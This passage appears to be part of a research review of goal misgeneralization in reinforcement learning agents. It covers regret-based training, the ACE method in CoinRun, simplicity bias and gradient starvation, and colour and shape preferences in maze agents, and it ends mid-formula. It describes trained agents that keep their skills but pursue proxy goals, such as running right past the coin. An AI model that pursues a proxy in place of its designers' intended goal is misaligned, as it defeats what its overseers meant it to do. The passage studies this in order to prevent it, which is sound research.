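Suppose the best possible return is 1 on every level. Suppose also that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing ($\alpha=0.01$), training gets within 0.02 of the best return ($\varepsilon=0.02$), pursuing the proxy lowers the return by more than 0.8 on a distinguishing level ($C=0.8$), and every level in deployment is distinguishing ($\beta=1$). Even if the proxy-pursuing policy scores 0 on every distinguishing level in training, it averages 0.99 in training, which is above the 0.98 threshold for near-optimal policies. In deployment, it averages less than 0.2.

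This policy is ruled out once distinguishing levels make up 2.5 per cent of training, because it loses more than 0.8 on each of them and its training loss then exceeds the margin of 0.02. At the same percentage, a policy that pursued the proxy on only half of the distinguishing levels could still lose as little as about 0.01, which is within the margin. Such a policy has the compound goal discussed earlier, but with a limit on how much reward it may lose.

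### Training on the levels with the most regret

If rare levels have too little influence on the average, designers could train on them more often. The trouble is that they may not know which levels those are, or even what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to find the levels through regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the policy gets:

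$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on a level where the coin is in the middle, whether or not anyone has thought of "move right" as a possible proxy. Minimax regret training sets the agent against an adversary, a procedure that picks the mixture of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest. The agent then looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

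$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

By their second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, for any mixture of the available levels. This follows because regret in deployment can't exceed regret on the worst possible mixture, and the minimum of that worst case is zero, since a policy that can observe which level it is in can be optimal on all of them. In the worked example, every policy that meets the condition with $\varepsilon=0.02$ has an average return of at least 0.98 in deployment. The proxy-pursuing policy doesn't meet the condition, because its regret is above 0.8 when an adversary picks only distinguishing levels.

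Compound goals, which combine a proxy goal with a list of exceptions, also fail if the adversary can choose from every level that deployment might contain. The list helps an agent that trains on a fixed set of levels, but an adversary will pick a level that isn't on it.

The guarantee rests on assumptions that may be hard to meet outside a game. Designers must be able to produce distinguishing levels before deployment, for example in a simulator, so that the adversary can find them and the agent can train on them. The reward must also be correct on those levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases, which are the cases the adversary looks for. The theorem also assumes a perfect adversary, although a similar guarantee holds for an imperfect one and weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short.

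When the agent can't observe everything about a level, two levels may look identical but have the coin behind different doors. No policy can be optimal on both, so the minimum worst-case regret is above zero. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning can then stall. Once the agent's regret is no higher than this minimum on any level, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't be reduced further, even if the agent could still improve elsewhere. This could leave a proxy goal in place. If the minimum were 0.3, a policy whose proxy goal caused a regret of 0.2 on every other level would still satisfy the minimax criterion. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter criterion and a training method for it, with which agents continued to learn where ordinary minimax regret training stalled.

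Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return, but this failed even on ordinary levels. In their corner maze, walls completely cut off the cheese in about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes, but these unsolvable mazes made up around 80 per cent of the adversary's collection in most runs. An agent learns nothing from a maze where no reward is possible. Such mazes have zero regret, so an adversary that selects levels by accurately measured regret would not favour them.

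### What regret-based training achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested the trained agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

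The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed mixture. In the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, it produced misgeneralizing agents until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough, and Langosco and colleagues had needed no more than 2 per cent in CoinRun, so the share needed varies by game. Within the dish game, it also depended on how the agent's input represented the dish, which is a matter of inductive bias.

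To check whether the low scores came from a lack of skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well the agents did on ordinary levels and how often they achieved the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. Among agents trained with the standard method, those that scored badly on the intended goal still did well on both measures, so they had kept their skills and used them to pursue the proxy goal.

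In practice, the regret-based methods have to approximate the perfect adversary. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same mixture as the standard method and keeps a collection of the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret for the agent to train on. ACCEL does the same but also edits levels from the collection, for instance by moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. When a rare distinguishing level turns up, ACCEL can fill the collection with variants of it.

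Both methods have to estimate the best possible return on a level to calculate regret. The realistic estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact solver, which was possible only because the games are simple.

In the corner maze, every combination of method and estimate prevented misgeneralization when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed 10 per cent. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. The extra computation lengthened a run in the corner maze from about 40 minutes to about 80.

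Other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, all of the main methods failed, because neither sampling from it nor making the permitted edits could produce one. Even then, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization if the researchers allowed it to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This fits the theorem's assumption that the adversary can reach such levels. The result also depended on the researchers including the right edit among those allowed.

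The worst result came from Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the realistic estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by luck. If it has never done well on a level, its best past return is low, and so is its estimated regret, even when its true regret is high. The adversary then selects too few of the levels that would correct the agent. This weakness is serious because designers are least likely to have an exact solver for complex tasks.

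The researchers also placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze. Agents trained with more advanced methods reached it in more of these positions, but some still failed at certain ones. "Go to the cheese unless it is in one of these squares" would describe such an agent quite well, so compound goals are not just a logical possibility.

Training for longer helped a little. In the dish game with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped producing misgeneralizing agents as training continued past 200 million steps. This is consistent with the theorem, because longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$ and so leave less room for a proxy. With even rarer distinguishing levels, 1,500 million steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

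### Keeping several goals in play

Regret-based training needs a correct reward on the levels that tell goals apart. Without one, designers can keep several candidate goals and postpone choosing between them. Shah and colleagues suggest representing all the functions that do well on the training data and deferring to humans where those functions disagree. They note that a system that acts only when every candidate agrees may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages over the candidates depends heavily on their initial weights.

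Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to CoinRun with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and gathered examples of situations that did and didn't bring reward. It then moved mainly right through 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing these images with the earlier examples, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

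Levels with randomly placed coins made it possible to distinguish two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. The coin and the right-hand end always appear together in the original levels, but images from the new levels show one without the other. These images don't show which goal the designers wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates. For the full ACE agent, a person would choose the right one of two images, each showing a situation with a high reward under one candidate. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The results on 50,000 test levels were:

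| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that switches at random between rightward moves | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with the human's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall. Together with the scores, this is good evidence that the coin had become part of the ACE agent's goal. The result shows that unrewarded experience of new situations can reveal an ambiguity that was not visible in the original data, and that a single human answer can then resolve it.

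Armstrong and colleagues' title overstates this result by describing it as solving goal misgeneralization. The ACE agent still missed the coin on 28.3 per cent of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of those misses came from dying or getting stuck. The human's choice also added new information about the intended goal, even though it wasn't a reward. That choice was enough because the intended goal was one of only two candidates and a picture could show the difference. The prudent agent averaged over the candidates instead of using the human's choice, but averaging is less attractive when serving one candidate means harming the other.

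The experiment covers one game, and because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't examine how it produced those two candidates out of the many that fit the data. The agent also had access to images of the changed levels before the test. An agent that first meets a new kind of situation in deployment would have no such images to learn from and would have to act on whichever goal it had learned in training.

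## Why one feature wins: ease of learning and chance

Agents trained in CoinRun repeatedly learned to run right, although several other goals would have earned just as much reward in training. The explanation must therefore lie in the learner, and the usual proposal is that networks learn whichever goal is easiest for them. When two goals are about equally easy to learn, the random seed can determine which one the agent learns.

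### What makes a goal easy to learn

A proxy may be easier to learn because it brings in reward more often. An agent that gets a signal only at the end of a long task has little to learn from. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and others, who noted in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when their designers train them on a proxy. This explanation fits Keys and Chests, where the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests. It fits CoinRun less well, since "move right" and "go to the coin" both lead to the 10-point reward at the same moment.

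A proxy may also depend on a simpler feature than the intended goal does. Running right takes hardly any vision, whereas going to the coin requires the network to recognize a small picture and locate it relative to the character.

Features also differ in salience, which is how readily a given network learns to rely on them. Most of the evidence on simplicity and salience comes from image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures rather than from reward. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data similar to the training data but fails when conditions change. One example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and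 to rely on how common pneumonia was there.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons in a toy dataset. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two classes: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple fully connected network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. They say a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, would not have taken this shortcut. The pictures and labels would be the same, so salience can't depend on the data alone.

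Agents with convolutional layers can still learn some goals based on location. The corner-maze agents' network had convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, which can use an object's position in the image.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so each cue alone was enough to predict the label. For example, all the objects in one class might be small red triangles. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures that broke this pattern.

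Scimeca and colleagues tested a feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and all three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The feedforward network and the transformer relied on it so completely that they did no better than chance on the other cues. The convolutional network made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When colour was removed from the matching cues, the networks relied mainly on size. The ranking hardly changed over 10 runs with different initial weights, so chance had little effect on which cue dominated.

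Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it from the input, which they call its availability. They found that networks can rely on a more available feature even when it is less predictive. This might help explain why agents in the corner maze kept heading for the corner after the cheese was no longer exactly there.

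### More room in weight space

One explanation for these preferences is that more settings of the weights produce some solutions than others. Suppose a solution works only if certain weights each lie within a particular tenth of their range, while the other weights can take any value. A solution that constrains 10 weights fills $10^{-10}$ of the space of possible settings, and one that constrains 13 fills $10^{-13}$. If training ended at a random setting that did well on the data, it would find the first solution 1,000 times as often as the second.

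Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied which functions networks compute when their weights are random. They used a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, for which there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. In a sample of 10 billion random weight settings, some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. The frequent functions were all simple, in the sense that their tables of outputs compressed well.

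This agrees with a bound from information theory:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. With $a=1$, a function that takes 10 more bits to describe has a bound about 1,000 times lower. The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

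To extend the argument from random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training samples close to uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data. They call this assumption informal, but argue that such large differences in volume will probably still affect the result of training even if the assumption is not exactly right.

Scimeca and colleagues found some support for this in trained networks. They took networks that each relied on one cue, shifted their weights by a random amount and trained them again. Networks that began with colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that began with another cue increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. Cues higher in the order of preference generally withstood larger shifts, although shape and size swapped places.

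*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post about a discussion at a summer school, applies the volume argument to goals. It suggests that "go to the end of the level" takes fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and so fills more of weight space. But the intended goal in CoinRun is just "go to the coin", and it is less obvious that this takes more parameters than going to the end. The post also notes that weights encode a policy, not a goal, so the argument works only if simple goals tend to have simple policies. It presents these ideas as guesses and proposes experiments to test them.

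### What the network learns first

A reply to the post recommends thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics". On this rival account, the solution that training reaches first can win even if others have more room, because learning it removes the pressure to learn anything else.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out a theory of it. A classifier learns from its errors. With the usual loss function for a choice between two classes, the strength with which an example pulls on the weights is proportional to

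$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the network already favours the right answer. An example on which the network is undecided ($m=0$) has a pull of 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $m$ to 5, the pull is about 0.007, or 75 times weaker. A second feature in the same example then has very little influence on the weights, however well it predicts the label.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers only two classes and an idealized, very wide network. In one of their experiments, they trained an ordinary network to separate two interlocking groups of points. When they shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training,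 a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization didn't change this. Penalizing large outputs did, because the network could no longer become so confident from one feature alone.

PPO doesn't use this loss, but something similar could happen. Once an agent reaches the coin on almost every level by running right, and the critic predicts this, few actions turn out much better than predicted, so PPO does little to strengthen a response to the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a comparable effect in maze agents, where a feature the agent already pursues hinders it from learning a new one.

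*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical result for language models that learn to reason from reward. In its idealized case, an easy and a hard chain of reasoning both lead to the right answer and earn the reward. The step towards the easy chain has the larger advantage, meaning that it raises the expected reward more, so training favours the easy chain.

The volume account and the order account usually predict the same winner, since a feature that needs few constraints also tends to be quick to learn. They differ on whether the path of training matters. If only volume mattered, a network would end up with the most plentiful solution wherever it started. But after small shifts, Scimeca and colleagues' networks mostly kept the cue they had begun with, even though colour solutions were more plentiful. So the feature a network ends up using depends on what it has already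 learned as well as on volume.

A simple solution that agents learn first may not last, either. The forum post describes another of Shah and colleagues' games, Tree Gridworld, in which the agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first, the agents chopped trees regardless of how many were left, but with more training they learned to chop only when more than six remained. Because the simple habit earned less reward, further training could still change it.

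Gradient starvation can even give rare counterexamples more influence on training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has mastered a shortcut, the examples that fit it stop contributing to the gradient, so the few that contradict it make up a larger share of what remains. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome the bias towards the shortcut. This may partly explain why randomly placing the coin in only 2 per cent of CoinRun levels had such a large effect, though Langosco and colleagues didn't test this.

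A network may also learn a feature without using it. In 2020, Harshay Shah and others joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to determine the label. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. Larger networks, regularization and several other changes made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same images and a method that ranks the components of what a network learns. It finds that networks generally do learn the photograph feature as well. An agent that ignores the coin might likewise have learned to recognize it.

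### Does "simple" predict anything?

These explanations can easily become circular. If our only reason for calling "move right" simpler than "go to the coin" is that agents learned it, we can't use its simplicity to explain why they learned it.

This mistake is easy to make because researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. Someone who knows the outcome can pick the notion that fits it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that one earlier measure was the difference between a model's accuracy on spurious features and its accuracy on reliable ones. That measure already depends on which features the model has learned to use.

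The way out is to measure how easy each feature is before the features compete. Scimeca and colleagues did this by finding the smallest version of their convolutional network that could learn to label the training pictures by one cue alone, with an error below 1 per cent:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

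The network also preferred the cues in this order when all of them were available. With only four cues, a random ranking would match 1 time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, made a more demanding test. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description has a fixed cost $L$, the number of bits needed to describe the solution itself, and a further cost $D$ for each of the $N$ examples, which is higher the worse the solution predicts the labels:

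$$\text{total cost}=L+N\cdot D$$

A simple but unreliable feature has a low $L$ and a high $D$. A complex and reliable one has the reverse. The complex feature becomes the better choice when the number of examples exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For instance, if the complex feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, the network should switch to it at about 50,000 examples.

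Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit in a picture was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable hint. In other versions, a pattern along the edge of the picture was a very reliable hint, but a network could use it only by memorizing many patterns. To estimate $L$ for one feature, the researchers scrambled all the others and measured how much data networks needed to learn that feature. They then trained new networks on the unscrambled pictures and recorded when the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

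The estimates of $L$ come from networks that could use only one feature, so this prediction isn't circular. The theory assumes that each solution uses a separate set of features and that networks switch abruptly, but the real networks shifted gradually and could use two features at once.

If the formula carries over to reinforcement learning, it also explains why Shah and colleagues' much larger set of CoinRun levels didn't help. "Move right" and "go to the coin" perform equally well on levels with the coin at the end, so the formula's denominator is zero and no amount of data favors the more complex goal.

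It is harder to measure how easy a feature is to learn when researchers can't scramble the other features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts and found that it rose when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label. Such a measure partly reflects how useful a feature is, and it can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than others.

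Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how quickly agents learn each goal on its own in CoinRun. A test could reward some agents for reaching the end of levels without coins and others for reaching coins in random places. Without such a measurement, the claim that "move right" is easier to learn is plausible but rests partly on the result it is supposed to explain.

A competing explanation is frequency. *Position* (2026), a paper about the study of training, cites evidence that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complex ones, but adds that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur especially often in the training data. Moving right is the correct choice on almost every frame of CoinRun, while the coin is in view only near the end. Agents may therefore have learned to move right because they had much more practice at it, even if the coin is just as simple to recognize.

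The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links it to ReLU, the standard activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, and adjusts it by training networks with other activation functions. So a goal that is easy to learn with one design may be harder to learn with another.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

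In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent could have learned to pursue either a visible object or a direction or place. In Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment, the alternatives were two visible features, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n=102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

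This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

The result seems to fit Scimeca and colleagues' finding that colour is easier to learn than shape, although shape outweighed colour in Brown and Young's mazes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the cause by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes.

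They first found that the agent in the original test often could not see the red line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

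A rough calculation suggests that the invisible lines don't explain the whole result. If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem is visible in 40 per cent of mazes, only the line in 10 per cent, both in 40 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. An agent with no preference, which went to the visible object when there was only one and otherwise chose at random, would reach the gem first in about 65 per cent of mazes. The actual figure was 89 per cent, so the preference was probably real, but the invisible lines weaken the evidence for it.

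### A smaller maze and a hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game to remove these problems. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and made sure their shapes stayed visible after shrinking. A training run now took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained on this version also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

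They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured episode length to check that the agents had kept their skills. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took about 96.

Measuring preferences requires a baseline, because an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other. In mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent hit the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time. Reaching an object first in 80 per cent of mazes therefore counts as a full preference for it.

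Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several equally skilful agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. This change is hard to explain if the agents had learned to go by colour and ignore shape, since neither line is yellow.

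### One colour channel at a time

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The pure colours in their mazes have these values:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
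| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

An agent can find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward in each case. An agent that relies on the green channel won't detect a red line well, so it should go to the yellow gem instead. An agent that relies on the red channel should have the same difficulty with a green line. These agents detect the yellow line in different ways, even though to a person they all appear to have learned to seek it.

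This doesn't fully explain why some agents preferred the green line to the yellow gem. Both objects have the maximum value in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel would need something else, such as shape, to choose between them. The agents may have learned to look for a line within one channel, in which case their goals included shape after all.

The original mazes also have textured backgrounds whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines had such different effects. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where a channel value of 0 is invisible, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike.

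When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. The researchers used this choice as a sign of which channel each agent relied on. If they were right, agents that preferred the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents confirmed this, with an agent's preference between the two lines accounting for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the gem ($R^2 = 0.56$).

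Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship, and another result contradicted their prediction. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had only one channel to use. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the choice of channel can't explain the split. Some agents may have relied more on shape and others on the absence of green, but the researchers don't explain the split.

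### One agent in 512

In some of the tests, a few agents behaved very differently from the rest. To look for more of these outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the maximum value in all three color channels, so agents could detect the line in more ways. Each agent was then tested in 1,000 mazes for each of 11 pairs of objects.

Agent 439 (each agent's number is its seed) was the only one of the 512 that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agents 56 and 3824 chose white and yellow lines about equally often, as if they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which the two colours differ. Agent 2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, so it failed there because it lacked capability.

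Anyone who searches this many results will find some oddities by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one agent's apparently circular preferences between three colours as chance because they were very slight. But the sampling error over 1,000 mazes is less than 2 percentage points, so chance in the choice of test mazes can't explain a strong preference like Agent 439's.

Such agents are easy to miss. If 1 in 512 training runs produces a particular goal, a researcher who trains 10 agents has about a 98 per cent chance of never seeing it. Shah and colleagues used 10 seeds in CoinRun, which is enough to show what agents usually learn but too few to reliably detect rare exceptions. The maze experiment also can't show where the exceptions come from, because the seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes.

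### What was arbitrary about the goals

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the agents' choice of colour channel arbitrary. It was arbitrary in that it could not be predicted before training. On a black background, the red and green channels show a yellow line equally well and neither is simpler, so small differences between runs could decide which one an agent learns to use. Scimeca and colleagues' runs were consistent because their cues differed greatly in difficulty, with colour needing less than a tenth as many parameters as shape.

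The agents generally pursued a visible property of the object that had earned them reward, such as its red component, its green component or its shape, so the choice was at least related to the reward. This is partly due to the design of the experiment, which put the line in a new position in each maze, with no other objects besides the walls and the agent. No fixed place or direction could therefore serve as a reliable proxy.

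Even so, nothing obvious about the rewarded object explains why Agent 1983 prefers blue to green. The agent learned to reach a red line on a black background. When it had to choose between a blue line and a green one, neither of which contains any red, it competently went for the blue line.

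## Predicting the learned goal from the training history

Researchers have struggled to explain other learned goals besides Agent 1983's preference for blue. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between those goals was often inexplicable. They tried to explain the choice as determined by subtle features of the environment.

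Brown and Young had more success by training many agents on a small set of objects. They looked for a rule that would predict an agent's preferences from only the ordered list of objects it had earned reward for. They trained most of the agents on two goals in sequence because developers also train current language models in several stages.

### Coloured shapes in a maze

The agents move through mazes on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Each agent's training mazes all contain a goal object of the same colour and shape, such as a red cross. The object can be black, red or blue, and a cross, plus, diamond or ring, so there are 12 possible goals. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. The object is in a random square each time, which rules out places and directions as proxies. But an agent trained to reach red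 crosses can earn full reward by going to anything red, to any cross, or only to red crosses.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They left out blue second goals because they expected blue to work just like red, since each takes up one colour channel. For a later analysis, they added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brings no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

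In each test episode, the agent faced two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first, or whether 200 steps went by without it reaching either. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. For an agent with one training stage, only 23 of these pairs include the object that used to earn it reward, and in the other 253 neither object had ever done so.

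### Consistent preferences

Nothing in training requires an agent to make consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. It might go for a green ring over a blue plus, a blue plus over a red circle, and a red circle over a green ring. Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score $s$ for each agent and assuming that the choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

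If A scores 1 higher than B, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores 1 higher than C, the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The researchers calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The 24 scores therefore summarize an agent's choices fairly well. They come from the agent's behaviour in the test, so they don't make its goal predictable from training. But an agent without such consistent choices would hardly have a stable goal to predict.

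Agents typically ignored most of the objects, though they pursued more of them if their training goals had included a greater variety of colours and shapes. The test doesn't show whether an agent ignores a green ring because of its goal (it has no tendency to approach green rings) or because of limited capability (its network barely detects them).

### What agents kept and what they failed to learn

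Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the agent's scores for all objects with that feature. "Valued" means only that the feature made the agent more likely to go for an object.

Among agents with one training stage, preferences varied with the training object. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average across the one-stage agents, shape had more influence than colour. Of the individual shapes and colours, crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

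An agent trained on two goals in sequence can keep preferences from the first. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. To check whether this was typical, the researchers took features that appeared only in an agent's first goal and compared that agent with others whose training was the same except for that feature. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal. The old preferences probably persisted because the second stage did not discourage them. The mazes with red crosses contained no blue objects or diamonds, so a tendency to approach them never reduced the agent's reward.

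Old values can also inhibit new ones. Another agent, trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, valued crosses far less and red more than an agent trained only on red crosses. After the first stage it already went to red objects, so it could find red crosses and had little to gain from learning their shape. The training curves fit this explanation. An agent's reward usually drops when its goal changes and then quickly recovers, but in some runs there was no drop, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features. Brown and Young compare the effect to gradient starvation in classifiers.

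The order of the goals can therefore matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross belonged to the second goal rather than the first. Swapping goals that had nothing in common had no strong effect.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with 10 numbers. It then simulates how reward would change those numbers over the agent's training history, without using any mazes or images.

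The value of an object is

$$v=\phi\cdot S\,w$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks which of the four colours and six shapes the object has, $w$ is the list of ten changing weights, and $S$ is a fixed table of saliences. In the simplest version, each feature has one salience, and an object's value is the sum of salience times weight for its colour and its shape. When the agent has to choose between objects A and B, the probability that it reaches A first is

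$$P(A)=\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

In each simulated training stage, $w$ changes step by step to increase

$$J=p+\tau\left[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

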